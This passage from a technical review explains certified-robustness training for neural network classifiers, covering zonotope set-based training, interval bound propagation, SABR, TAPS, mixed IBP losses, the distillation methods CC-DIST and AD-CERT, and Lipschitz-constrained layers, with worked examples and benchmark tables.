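The output has centre 0.25 and generators (0, 0.125, 0.125), so its range is exactly [0, 0.5], whereas IBP returned [0, 1]. The range is tighter because the two units' contributions cancel in the column for x. In the two-class example, where the gap is 0.8 − y, the zonotope gives a smallest gap of 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.3, which proves the robustness that IBP could not.

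Zonotopes are not always tighter than boxes, however. After the first ReLU, the neuron a has centre 0.25 and generators 0.5 and 0.25, so its zonotope range is [−0.5, 1], while IBP gives the exact range [0, 1]. The zonotope range includes negative numbers, which a ReLU can never output, because the method encloses the ReLU's bent graph in a sloping band that extends below zero at one end. The range for the single neuron is worse, but the zonotope keeps track of how that neuron depends on x. This trade-off helps when later layers combine neurons whose dependence on x cancels, and hurts when they do not.

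The errors also grow quickly with the perturbation radius. If a neuron has centre c and its interval has radius r, the size of the new generator is

e = (r² − c²)/(4r) when r is larger than |c|, and 0 otherwise

With c = 1, a radius of 1 adds no error, a radius of 2 adds 0.375 and a radius of 4 adds about 0.94. Later layers then receive wider intervals, so more of their units become unstable. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) measured the combined effect in eight-layer networks. As the perturbation radius grew by two orders of magnitude, the ratio of the zonotope enclosure's size to that radius grew twelvefold.

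For ReLU units, the band has the same two edges as the Wong–Kolter relaxation. Its slope m is the fraction λ that Jovanović and colleagues blamed for that relaxation's poor training results. Koller and colleagues trained at smaller radii, 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, so their results do not show whether the new loss would avoid the problem at large radii.

The same five steps work for the hyperbolic tangent and the logistic sigmoid, two smooth S-shaped activation functions. For tanh, the extreme errors occur at l, at u or at the two points ±artanh(√(1 − m)), where the curve is parallel to the line. Koller and colleagues prove that their band never has a larger area than an earlier one by Singh and colleagues, which uses the smaller of the two slopes at the ends of the interval. On [−1, 1], the error is about ±0.08 with the newer band and ±0.34 with the earlier one. However, the earlier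 band gives the neuron's exact output range, about ±0.76, while the newer one gives ±0.84. As with the ReLU, a band with a smaller area captures the dependence on the input more accurately but does not guarantee a tighter range.

### A loss for position and size

DiffAI had already trained networks with zonotopes in 2018, and in 2020 Kopetzki and Günnemann differentiated a loss through their own zonotope construction. They use the formula for the minimum above to compute the smallest gap in the enclosure for each wrong class. If the network classifies the input correctly and some gap is negative, they add the absolute value of the most negative gap to the ordinary loss as a robustness term. In the example, the smallest gap is 0.3, so this term is zero and does not push training to shrink the enclosure further.

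The loss of Koller and colleagues keeps shrinking it. For an output enclosure Y with centre c and generator matrix G, they minimise

(1 − τ) · L(c, y) + (τ/ε) · ‖Y‖

Here y is the correct label and L is an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy. The first term rewards a correct answer at the centre of the enclosure, and the second penalises the enclosure's size. The weight τ lies between 0 and 1, and the main experiments used values from 0.005 to 0.1.

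The size ‖Y‖ is the F-radius, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of G, divided by the number n of outputs:

‖Y‖ = (1/n) · √( Σᵢⱼ Gᵢⱼ² )

Volume, a more obvious measure of size, takes a lot of computation for a zonotope and is zero for any flat enclosure, however long. Dividing by ε expresses the size of the output relative to that of the input, up to a constant factor, so a good value of τ depends less on the radius.

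In the example with the single output y, the F-radius is

√(0² + 0.125² + 0.125²) ≈ 0.177

The F-radius is smaller than the true half-width of y's range, which is 0.25. With one output and q generators, the half-width always lies between the F-radius and √q times the F-radius. The F-radius also depends on which generators represent the set. A single generator of 0.25 describes the same interval [0, 0.5] as two generators of 0.125, but its F-radius is 0.25 instead of 0.177, so training can treat the two representations differently.

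The half-width of the network's outputs does bound the variation. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026), which trains robot controllers that act on camera images, minimises a bound on this half-width. The F-radius has the advantage of a smooth gradient that takes the size of each generator into account. The half-width uses absolute values, so its gradient is equally strong for large and small generators.

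The loss of Koller and colleagues also lacks a property that the IBP loss has, because it is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss. In the two-class example, the scores are 0.8 and y, so n is 2 and the F-radius halves to 0.088. With ε = 1 and τ = 0.1, the loss is

0.9 × log(1 + exp(−0.55)) + 0.1 × 0.088 ≈ 0.42

The true worst-case loss is about 0.55. A low value of this loss therefore does not guarantee robustness, which has to be verified on the trained network. The enclosure is still sound, so a small enclosure around a correctly classified centre makes verification easier.

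### All directions against the furthest output

Koller and colleagues present their loss as a generalisation of TRADES, whose penalty depends only on the furthest output that an attack finds. The F-radius includes every generator of the enclosure, so it covers every direction in which the output can move, including any that an attack would miss.

However, the F-radius also counts harmless changes in the output. In the earlier case of two classes that score h + 1 and h, with h between 0 and 2, the gap is always 1. The zonotope has centre (2, 1) and the single generator (1, 1), so its F-radius is about 0.71 even though no perturbation can change the prediction. Training with the F-radius would still favour a smaller enclosure. A penalty that compares predicted probabilities, as TRADES does with cross-entropy, would be unaffected, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities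 unchanged. The F-radius also ignores the correct label, so it penalises a change that raises the correct score as much as one that lowers it. It also counts outputs that are in the enclosure only because of approximation errors.

The accuracy terms differ too. TRADES computes its ordinary loss at the network's output for x, while set-based training computes it at the centre of the output zonotope. These are usually different points, because every unstable ReLU shifts the centre. In the example, the network outputs 0 at x = 0, but the centre of the enclosure is 0.25. The ordinary loss is about 0.37 at the output and about 0.46 at the centre. The two points move closer together as the enclosure shrinks.

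"Generalisation" is therefore best read loosely, since no choice of τ turns the set-based loss into TRADES.

### From a gradient set to one update

Training the network requires knowing how the loss changes with the output enclosure. The enclosure is a zonotope with centre c and generator matrix G, so Koller and colleagues take the derivative of the loss with respect to each. They use the two derivatives, c′ and G′, as the centre and generator matrix of a second zonotope, the gradient set. A point c + Gβ in the enclosure receives the gradient c′ + G′β.

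The F-radius does not depend on the centre, so it contributes nothing to c′. Its derivative with respect to the generators is

G / (n² ‖Y‖)

Koller and colleagues print n instead of n² in the denominator. The two agree when there is one output, and otherwise the difference is a constant factor that acts like a different choice of τ. In the example with the single output y, the derivative is

(0, 0.125, 0.125) / 0.177 ≈ (0, 0.71, 0.71)

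The gradient is 1.41 at the upper end of the enclosure, where y = 0.5. It is 0 at the centre and −1.41 at the lower end. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the size penalty pulls points toward the centre, more strongly the further out they lie. The accuracy term adds the same vector, (1 − τ) times the gradient of L at the centre, to every point, so it moves the enclosure as a whole.

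Next, the method carries the gradient set backward through the layers. For an affine layer, both parts are multiplied by the transposed weight matrix, as in ordinary backpropagation:

c′ becomes Wᵀc′, and G′ becomes WᵀG′

In the forward pass through an activation layer, the slope m and the error e depend on the bounds l and u, which depend on the incoming centre and generators. The backward pass therefore applies the product rule. One term multiplies the gradient by the slope as if the slope were fixed, and the other terms account for the changes in the slope and in the two errors.

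In the example, the contributions of x cancel in the output, so the part with a fixed slope gives no reason to change the weight between x and the first ReLU. The further parts do, because a larger weight widens the unit's interval and increases its error. At c = 0, the error e grows a quarter as fast as the interval's radius. Multiplying 0.25 by the output weight 0.5 and the gradient 0.71 gives a derivative of about 0.088 for the first-layer weight, so training reduces this weight.

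For a given radius, the formula for e gives the largest error when the unit's interval is centred on zero, and no error when the interval lies entirely on one side of zero. The size penalty therefore also pushes unstable units toward being always on or always off, which makes a network easier to verify. Dead units, which are always off, reduce the F-radius most because they pass on no generators, so the penalty favours them, much as the IBP loss does. On its own, the penalty would be lowest for a network with constant output, so the accuracy term has to counteract it. Koller and colleagues also use the initialisation of Shi and colleagues and put batch normalisation after every affine layer except the last.

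Finally, the method updates the weights. Let c and G describe the zonotope that enters an affine layer, and c′ and G′ the gradient set at its output. The derivative of the loss with respect to the weight matrix is

c′cᵀ + G′Gᵀ

and the derivative with respect to the bias is c′. In spite of the name "gradient set", each layer therefore receives one ordinary matrix of updates, with one number per weight. The set exists only on the way to that matrix.

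For the last layer of the example, G′ is (0, 0.71, 0.71), and the incoming generators are (0.5, 0.25, 0) for a and (−0.5, 0, 0.25) for b. Multiplying each row of generators by G′ entry by entry and adding the products gives a gradient of 0.177 for each of the two output weights. With a learning rate of 0.1 and only the size penalty, weighted at 1, one step lowers both weights from 0.5 to about 0.482. The F-radius falls from 0.177 to 0.171, and the range of y shrinks to [0, 0.482].

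The set affects the update through the product G′Gᵀ, which is a sum of one matrix per generator. Suppose independent coin tosses set each factor in β to −1 or 1, and ordinary training computes its update from the matching point of the incoming zonotope and that point's gradient. The average update over all possible tosses is exactly c′cᵀ + G′Gᵀ. Zonotope training therefore gets the average over 2^q corner points without evaluating any of them individually.

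A loss that depends on one worst-case output behaves differently. If β* is the choice of factors that produces this output and g is the gradient there, the same calculation gives

g (c + Gβ*)ᵀ

Each such update uses only one output, although the worst case may change from one update to the next. This is what Koller and colleagues mean when they write that earlier methods discard set-based information. The difference between the updates is real, but it does not follow that the extra information improves the network. The worst-case output determines whether the network is robust, and part of the F-radius's influence is on outputs that pose no threat.

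### The cost of the generators

Ordinary training sends one vector per input through the network. Zonotope training sends the centre and all q generators. The input ball has one generator per feature, and each neuron in an activation layer can add another. A network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 ReLU units can therefore reach 984 generators. Koller and colleagues bound the time for one training step by a constant times

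N² · q · K

where N is the width of the widest layer and K is the number of layers. Ordinary training has the same bound without q. Since q itself grows with the width, doubling the width of every layer, including the input, multiplies the bound by eight.

In practice, the slowdown was much smaller than q. On a six-layer convolutional network for MNIST, Koller and colleagues measured the following times per epoch, each the fastest of five runs:

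| Training method | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.1 |
| IBP | 19.9 |
| TRADES | 49.6 |
| SABR | 52.0 |
| Zonotope | 61.2 |

Zonotope training took ten times as long as ordinary training, about three times as long as IBP and about a quarter longer than TRADES. Much of the time saved probably comes from the graphics processor, which handles many generators at once, and from two shortcuts that reduce the number of generators. *Manual v2026*, by Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues, documents the implementation in CORA, a MATLAB toolbox. The training options include separate limits on the number of generators for the input set and for approximation errors.

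#### Carrying errors as intervals

The first shortcut stops the activation layers from adding generators. Koller and colleagues carry the approximation errors through the network as intervals and combine them with the zonotope only at the end. During the pass, the set is therefore a zonotope plus a box, which *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) calls a hybrid zonotope and traces to work by Goubault and Putot in 2008. *PaRoT* (2020), a framework for robust training, offers this shape alongside plain boxes and zonotopes, and notes that zonotopes can take more computation than boxes.

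In the example, the shortcut leaves the output range at [0, 0.5], because the two errors of 0.25 become an interval with radius 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.25 at the output. The F-radius rises from 0.177 to 0.25 because one generator replaces two. The shortcut does widen the range when the same error reaches two neurons and a later layer subtracts one from the other. If that error is 0.25, generators would cancel to give the correct radius of 0, but intervals add up to a radius of 0.5. The shortcut still preserves the dependence on the input, since the input generators pass through the network as vectors.

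#### Building the input set from attacks

The second shortcut replaces the ball at the input with a smaller zonotope. Koller and colleagues run several attacks on x, for example with FGSM. If there are k attacks and δ₁, …, δₖ are the changes that they make to the input, the new input set has

centre x + (δ₁ + … + δₖ)/k and generators δ₁/k, …, δₖ/k

An MNIST image then needs only k generators instead of 784. The idea extends SABR, which places a small box around a single attack point. A smaller input set also reduces approximation errors, which puts less pressure on the network to become simple. In an ablation on a small MNIST network, the two kinds of input set gave nearly the same accuracy.

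This set always contains x, because setting every factor to −1 gives x. Setting every factor to 1 gives a point twice as far from x as the average of the attack points, and this point can lie outside the ball. Take a single feature with x = 0 and ε = 1. If two attacks both end at 1, the set is [0, 2], which leaves out half of the ball and includes values outside it. If the attacks end at 1 and −1, the set is [−1, 1], the entire ball. With k ≥ 3 attacks in linearly independent directions, the set contains the average of the attack points but not the points themselves, because each attack's perturbation has a weight of at most 2/k.

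When inputs have many features, k generators also cover only a low-dimensional slice of the ball. Ten attacks on an MNIST image span at most ten of its 784 dimensions. If a harmful change lies outside that slice, the enclosure need not contain the resulting output, and the size penalty may not account for it. Training with this shortcut therefore depends on the quality of the attacks, as adversarial training does, although it still encloses the outputs of all inputs between and around them. The F-radius covers every direction only within the set that enters the network, which here is not the whole ball.

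This does not affect the certificates. After training, Koller and colleagues verify each test input with the full ball, and a positive result holds for every allowed perturbation, however the network was trained. Verifying 10,000 MNIST images with one zonotope pass each took about 30 minutes on the six-layer network. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2026) extends set-based training to controllers, which learn from rewards instead of labels.

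## Losses that combine attacks with sets

The strongest certified training methods for ReLU networks now mix the loss at an attack point with a loss from interval bounds, instead of minimising an upper bound on the worst-case loss. A low training loss therefore no longer guarantees a low worst-case loss, but the networks are more accurate, especially at small radii. One such method, MTL-IBP, minimises a weighted sum of an attack loss and the IBP loss. In the CTBENCH results that Melis and colleagues list for CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was higher than that of plain IBP by about 11 points at ε = 2/255 and 6 points at 8/255. Its certified accuracy was about 8 points higher at 2/255 but almost the same at 8/255.

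According to De Palma and colleagues, researchers turned to mixed losses because better verifiers, which use branch and bound, could certify networks without the tight intervals that plain IBP training produces. Training then only has to make the network simple enough for these verifiers, leaving more freedom to fit the data.

COLT (Balunović and Vechev, 2020) was an early method of this kind. It trains the network in stages, each time enclosing the outputs of the first layers in a zonotope, searching the zonotope for a point with a high loss, and training the remaining layers on that point. In the earlier comparison with IBP, COLT did well at 2/255 but fell behind at 8/255. The staged training also takes a lot of computation, and later methods reached higher accuracy with simpler losses.

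### SABR and TAPS

SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies IBP to a small box around an attack point. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets the size of the box:

1. Run an attack such as PGD to find a point x′ with a high loss.
2. Clip every feature of x′ to within (1 − λ)ε of its original value.
3. Draw a box of radius λε around the clipped point. The clipping ensures that this box lies inside the perturbation set.
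4. Propagate the box with IBP and compute the cross-entropy from the resulting lower bounds on the gaps.

In short, if x_λ is the clipped point,

L_SABR = IBP loss on the box with centre x_λ and radius λε

With λ = 0 this is the loss at the attack point, and with λ = 1 it is the ordinary IBP loss.

The earlier example network shows the benefit. Its output is y = 0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x), where x lies between −1 and 1, and the score gap is 0.8 − y. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the attack finds x = 1, one of the two worst points. Clipping moves this point to 0.9, so the box is [0.8, 1]. The second ReLU outputs zero throughout the box, so IBP gives the exact range of y, [0.4, 0.5]. The smallest gap is 0.3 and the loss is 0.55, the true worst-case loss. IBP on the full interval gave 0.80.

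A weaker attack would make the same loss too low. If the attack stopped at x = 0.3, the box would be [0.2, 0.4], the smallest gap would be 0.6 and the loss would be 0.44. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, note that SABR is not a sound approximation of robustness for this reason, but that it accumulates less approximation error and so regularises the network less. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, SABR also multiplies the interval bounds by 0.8 before each ReLU, so the bounds may not enclose even the outputs of the small box.

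TAPS, which Mao and colleagues also introduced in 2023, reverses the order and puts the intervals before the attack. It splits the network into a first part f₁ and a second part f₂. IBP carries the whole perturbation set through f₁ and produces a box Z. An attack then searches Z for the point that makes each gap smallest after f₂:

gapᵢ ≈ smallest gapᵢ(f₂(z)) that the attack finds for z in Z

The box Z contains impossible points, which makes the loss too high, but the attack may miss the worst point in Z, which makes the loss too low. TAPS relies on these two errors partly cancelling, which may not happen in a particular case. In the example network, splitting after the ReLUs gives Z = [0, 1] × [0, 1]. The attack would find the impossible point where both units equal 1, giving a loss of 0.80, the same as for IBP.

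A variant called STAPS starts from SABR's small box instead of the whole perturbation set. Both variants take a lot of computation, because they run a separate attack for every class. Melis and colleagues give the time per batch as

2t + K(M + 1)(T − t)

for TAPS and (M + 2)T for SABR. In these formulas, T is the time for ordinary training, t is the part of T spent on f₁, K is the number of classes and M is the number of attack steps. With ten classes, eight steps and a split that divides the time equally, TAPS takes 46 times as long as ordinary training and SABR ten times.

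### Weighted sums and weighted products

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, asked whether such careful constructions were necessary. They tried three simple ways to combine an attack loss with the IBP loss, each with a weight α between 0 and 1. MTL-IBP, named after multi-task learning, takes the weighted sum:

L_MTL = (1 − α) · L_attack + α · L_IBP

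Exp-IBP takes the weighted geometric mean, so the weight moves into the exponents:

L_Exp = L_attack^(1−α) · L_IBP^α

CC-IBP, for "convex combination", mixes the gaps before it computes a loss. For each wrong class i, it uses

gapᵢ = (1 − α) · (gapᵢ at the attack point) + α · (IBP lower bound on gapᵢ)

and takes the cross-entropy of the results.

De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses expressive if the loss increases continuously with a single parameter α, from the attack loss L_attack at α = 0 to the IBP loss L_IBP at α = 1. The three losses above meet this definition, and so does SABR with α = λ.

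The same α can have very different effects in different losses. Suppose the attack loss is 1 and the IBP loss is 100. The table gives the combined loss, assuming two classes for CC-IBP.

| Weight α | MTL-IBP | CC-IBP | Exp-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 1.73 | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 10.5 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 50.3 | 10 |

Training depends on how each combined loss responds to changes in the IBP and attack losses. At α = 0.1, halving the IBP loss from 100 to 50 lowers the MTL-IBP loss by 46%, while halving the attack loss lowers it by only 4%. The same two changes lower the Exp-IBP loss by 7% and 46%, respectively. This is because MTL-IBP adds the two losses, so the larger one dominates even with a small weight, whereas Exp-IBP multiplies them, so only proportional changes matter, however large the IBP loss is.

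De Palma and colleagues prove that, with cross-entropy, the Exp-IBP and CC-IBP losses never exceed the MTL-IBP loss at the same α. Exp-IBP therefore needs a larger α for a similar effect. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they chose an α of 0.004 for MTL-IBP, 0.01 for CC-IBP and 0.095 for Exp-IBP. At 8/255, where branch and bound is less effective and the network has to be easier to verify, they used 0.5 for all three.

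The attack is usually a single large step from a random starting point. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, however, De Palma and colleagues used eight steps and an attack radius of 4.2/255, while keeping the radius of the intervals at 2/255. Like the factor of 0.8 in SABR, this gives the attack more influence. It also means the attack point can lie outside the perturbation set, so L_attack may no longer be a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

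### Does the formula matter?

With tuned weights, the three losses gave similar results. The table shows clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 80.09% / 63.78% | 53.71% / 35.27% | 38.61% / 26.39% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11% / 63.24% | 53.35% / 35.44% | 37.56% / 26.09% |
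| Exp-IBP | 80.61% / 61.65% | 53.97% / 35.04% | 38.71% / 26.18% |

De Palma and colleagues conclude that expressivity matters more than the particular formula. Their best evidence is that tuning SABR on TinyImageNet raised its clean accuracy to 38.68% and its certified accuracy to 25.85%, close to the new losses. The best earlier result for SABR was 28.97% and 21.36%. They chose the settings on the same images they used for evaluation, as is common in this field, so small differences between the losses mean little. Kaulen and colleagues later found that even these methods had been undertuned.

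Results also depend on the training procedure, not just the weight α. Fan and Li had already used the MTL-IBP formula as a baseline in 2021, with α fixed at 0.5 and training in stages like COLT's. IBP certified 26.22% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 for their network. De Palma and colleagues used the same formula and weight, and IBP certified 34.61%. They attribute the difference to Fan and Li's staged training and to their own use of the initialisation and regularisation of Shi and colleagues.

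De Palma and colleagues found that the α that brought the training loss closest to the worst-case loss did not give the best network at radius 2/255 or 8/255. They tested CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR on CIFAR-10 images held out from training. They estimated the worst-case loss by running branch and bound for 15 seconds on each gap for each of 100 images, then selected the networks with the lowest sum of clean loss and estimated worst-case loss. The training loss of these networks was higher than the estimate at 2/255 and lower at 8/255.

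### Unsound training, sound proofs

A mixed loss can be above or below the true worst-case loss, so its value can't be used to prove that the network is robust. As with zonotope training, that proof requires running a verifier over the full perturbation set after training.

The proof depends more on branch and bound when the weight on the intervals, α, is smaller. At 8/255, where α is 0.5, IBP alone certified 34.61% of images for MTL-IBP, and branch and bound raised this only to 35.44%. At 2/255, α is 0.01 or less for MTL-IBP and CC-IBP, and the trained networks' intervals are much looser relative to the gaps a proof requires.

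Verification can therefore take longer than training. Melis and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network for 2/255 in about seven hours, but certifying the test images took about three days, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. At 8/255, training took about four hours and certification about ten. De Palma reports that verifying a network on a reduced version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes took about 12 days. These times are acceptable for a benchmark but too long for checking each input as it arrives in a running system.

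### CC-DIST: learning a teacher's features

Two methods from 2026 use knowledge distillation to improve the attack part of the combined loss. They start with a teacher, a network that has already undergone adversarial training, and aim to transfer some of its higher accuracy, both on clean images and under attack, to a student network that remains verifiable.

De Palma's CC-DIST, from February 2026, transfers features, which are the values that enter the last affine layer. The teacher and the student have the same seven-layer architecture, so their features match one to one. Let h be the student's features and t the teacher's features at the clean input x. Ideally, the student's features would stay close to t throughout the perturbation set, and the penalty would be

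max over x′ in B(x) of ‖h(x′) − t‖²

This maximum is as hard to compute as the worst-case loss, and CC-DIST treats it in the same way. An attack point gives a lower bound and IBP gives an upper bound. For each feature j, CC-DIST shrinks the IBP interval toward the value at the attack point x*:

lⱼ = (1 − α) · hⱼ(x*) + α · (IBP lower bound on hⱼ)

uⱼ = (1 − α) · hⱼ(x*) + α · (IBP upper bound on hⱼ)

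The penalty R then adds up the squared distance from the teacher's value to the further end of each interval:

R = Σⱼ max( (lⱼ − tⱼ)², (uⱼ − tⱼ)² )

Suppose that one feature equals 1 at the attack point, its IBP interval is [0, 4] and the teacher's value is 2. With α = 0.01, the shrunken interval is [0.99, 1.03] and the penalty is about 1.02, almost the same as at the attack point alone. With α = 0.5, the interval is [0.5, 2.5] and the penalty is 2.25. The full loss is

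L_CC-IBP + (5/w) · R

where w is the number of features. Both terms use the same α, and De Palma kept the factor 5/w in all main experiments.

De Palma trained each network six times with and without the penalty. The table shows average accuracies, with CC-IBP before the arrow and CC-DIST after it. "ImageNet64" is the reduced ImageNet.

| Setting | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
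| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% → 81.59% | 69.03% → 70.62% | 63.51% → 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% → 55.18% | 36.06% → 36.40% | 34.89% → 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% → 43.86% | 30.00% → 32.30% | 26.45% → 27.61% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.41% → 28.62% | 16.75% → 18.35% | 13.56% → 14.12% |

The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, except for the two robustness measures at 8/255, so the penalty improves all three accuracies at small radii but only clean accuracy at the large one. De Palma attributes this to the gap between teacher and student. The teacher's clean accuracy was about 7 points higher than the student's at 2/255 and 23 points higher at 8/255. A student that has to be verifiable at 8/255 may be unable to reproduce much of what the teacher computes.

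On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, feature distillation also raised the average certified accuracy of two other losses, SABR (from 63.54% to 64.33%) and MTL-IBP (from 63.21% to 64.09%), but only the MTL-IBP gain was statistically clear. At 8/255, it did not raise certified accuracy for either loss.

### AD-CERT: learning a teacher's predictions

AD-CERT, which Melis and colleagues introduced in June 2026, uses the teacher's predicted probabilities instead of its features. Let p be the probabilities that the teacher gives for the clean input x, and q those that the student gives at the attack point. The loss is

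(1 − α) · Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) + α · L_IBP

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The attack targets the student, and the teacher stays fixed. The IBP term is the ordinary one and doesn't involve the teacher. Each batch needs only one more forward pass than in MTL-IBP, through the teacher.

The first term amounts to adversarial training with soft labels. Its derivative with respect to the student's score for class i is qᵢ − pᵢ. In ordinary adversarial training, pᵢ would be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The difference matters because ordinary cross-entropy never reaches its minimum. It keeps falling as the gaps grow, so training always favours wider ones. With soft labels, the best gap between classes i and j is finite:

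log(pᵢ/pⱼ)

If the teacher gives 90% to the correct class and 10% to a single wrong class, the target is log 9, or about 2.2. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother and easier to combine with IBP.

The distillation term can exceed the worst-case loss. If the teacher gives two classes 50% each, and the student gives the correct one 99% everywhere in the perturbation set, the worst-case loss is 0.01 but the distillation term is about 1.61. AD-CERT therefore does not meet the definition of an expressive loss, as Melis and colleagues acknowledge, though α still controls the balance. On TinyImageNet, lowering α from 0.05 to 0.0005 raised clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply.

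Melis and colleagues built AD-CERT in the CTBENCH library and used the same seven-layer architecture for teacher and student. The table compares AD-CERT's clean and certified accuracy with published results for the other methods.

| Setting | MTL-IBP | CC-DIST | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.18% / 98.37% | – | 99.25% / 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.74% / 93.90% | – | 98.85% / 93.98% |
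| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 78.82% / 64.41% | 81.55% / 64.60% | 79.21% / 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.28% / 35.41% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 53.69% / 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 35.97% / 27.73% | 43.78% / 27.88% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of any ReLU network in all five settings, but its lead over CC-DIST is at most half a percentage point. CC-DIST has higher clean accuracy wherever both have results, by 1.4 to 3.7 percentage points. At 8/255, SortNet has higher certified accuracy than either, at 40.39%. SortNet is an architecture with a built-in limit on how fast its outputs can change.

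Without the IBP term, a student trained to match the teacher only on clean CIFAR-10 images had 0.52% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with the teacher's 42.48%. A student trained to match the teacher's clean predictions at attack points had 41.64%. With the IBP term restored, the teacher's robustness mattered less. At 8/255, AD-CERT certified 35.85% of images with an adversarially trained teacher and 35.37% with an ordinary one. Soft labels may therefore account for part of the benefit even when the teacher is not robust.

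### The controlled comparison

Published results come from different code, teachers and verifiers, so Melis and colleagues also compared the two distillation methods in CTBENCH, using the same teacher, training procedure and verifier for both.

| Setting | Method | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.38% | 65.20% |
| | CC-DIST | 81.04% | 69.97% | 59.80% |
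| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.49% | 36.46% | 35.60% |
| | CC-DIST | 54.32% | 35.69% | 34.55% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 41.38% | 30.68% | 27.68% |
| | CC-DIST | 43.79% | 32.66% | 23.57% |

AD-CERT's lead in certified accuracy is now 5.40 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 1.05 points at 8/255 and 4.11 points on TinyImageNet. Most of the increase comes from CC-DIST doing worse than in De Palma's experiments. At 2/255, CC-DIST certified 59.80% of images, down from the published 64.60%. De Palma's six runs averaged 64.43%, with a confidence interval of ±0.24 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

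Melis and colleagues gave every method the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT. They note that the most important settings, including α, match De Palma's, and that more tuning of CC-DIST and its teacher could narrow the gap. They name the teacher as the main remaining difference. When they tried four teachers at 8/255, CC-DIST's certified accuracy ranged from 33.75% to 34.81%, and AD-CERT was ahead by at least 0.8 points each time. They did not repeat this test at 2/255, where the gap is largest.

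They also suggest that CC-DIST may regularise the network too strongly, because it uses interval bounds in both parts of its loss. The results at small radii do not fit this explanation well. Stronger interval regularisation usually lowers clean accuracy and makes proofs easier, but CC-DIST had higher clean accuracy and more images that resisted AutoAttack but that the verifier could not prove robust. That pattern looks more like training that puts too little emphasis on verifiability. The 5.40 points therefore measure the difference between the methods in one particular setup. Compared with CC-DIST's published results at 2/255, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is about half a point higher and its clean accuracy is more than two points lower.

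## Lipschitz limits and randomized smoothing

Two other approaches give guarantees without carrying a set through the network. Lipschitz limits are built into the network so that its output cannot change faster than a known rate. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. Most work on both uses the ℓ2 ball as the perturbation set, which contains every input within a given Euclidean distance of the original.

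### A margin divided by a constant

A function F is L-Lipschitz if every pair of inputs x and x′ satisfies

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant of F, and it depends on the norm that measures the distances. If F gives the scores of a classifier, L limits how fast the margin, the lead of the top score over the runner-up, can shrink. Under the ℓ∞ norm, a perturbation of size r can lower the top score by Lr and raise the runner-up by Lr. Under the ℓ2 norm, the squares of the two changes add up to at most (Lr)², so the margin shrinks by at most √2 · Lr. The prediction therefore cannot change within a radius of

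margin / (2L) for ℓ∞, or margin / (√2 · L) for ℓ2

With a margin of 0.8 and L = 1, the certified radius is 0.4 in ℓ∞ and about 0.57 in ℓ2. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that computing this certificate takes only one forward pass once L is known.

The certified radius can be smaller than the true one. In the earlier example network, the two scores are 0.8 and y = 0.5|x|. At x = 0 the margin is 0.8, and the prediction changes only when |x| exceeds 1.6. The scores have a Lipschitz constant of 0.5, so the formula certifies a radius of 0.8. This is half the true radius because the formula allows for a drop in the top score, which is constant here. In a larger network L is unknown, and the simplest upper bound is the product of the layers' constants. In the example that product is 1, because it doesn't account for the fact that the two ReLUs are never positive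 together, and the certified radius falls to 0.4. IBP would certify 0.8 and a zonotope the full 1.6.

For an ordinarily trained deep network, the product is usually far too large to be useful. A large margin does not by itself make a network robust. Brau and colleagues show that, on one CIFAR-10 image, a standard network's margin of 10.2 falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. On the same image, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

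### Layers that keep the constant at one

If each layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole chain of layers. ReLU meets this condition. For an affine layer under the ℓ2 norm, the constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix W can stretch a vector. Most designs are meant to make W orthogonal (WᵀW = I), so that it preserves the length of every vector. The layer then doesn't stretch perturbations or shrink the differences between inputs that the margin depends on.

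Brau and colleagues sort the methods by where they impose the constraint. The oldest adds a penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the loss, which brings W close to orthogonal but gives no strict bound. Most methods instead compute W from free parameters θ through a formula that always gives a valid matrix, such as

W = exp(θ − θᵀ)

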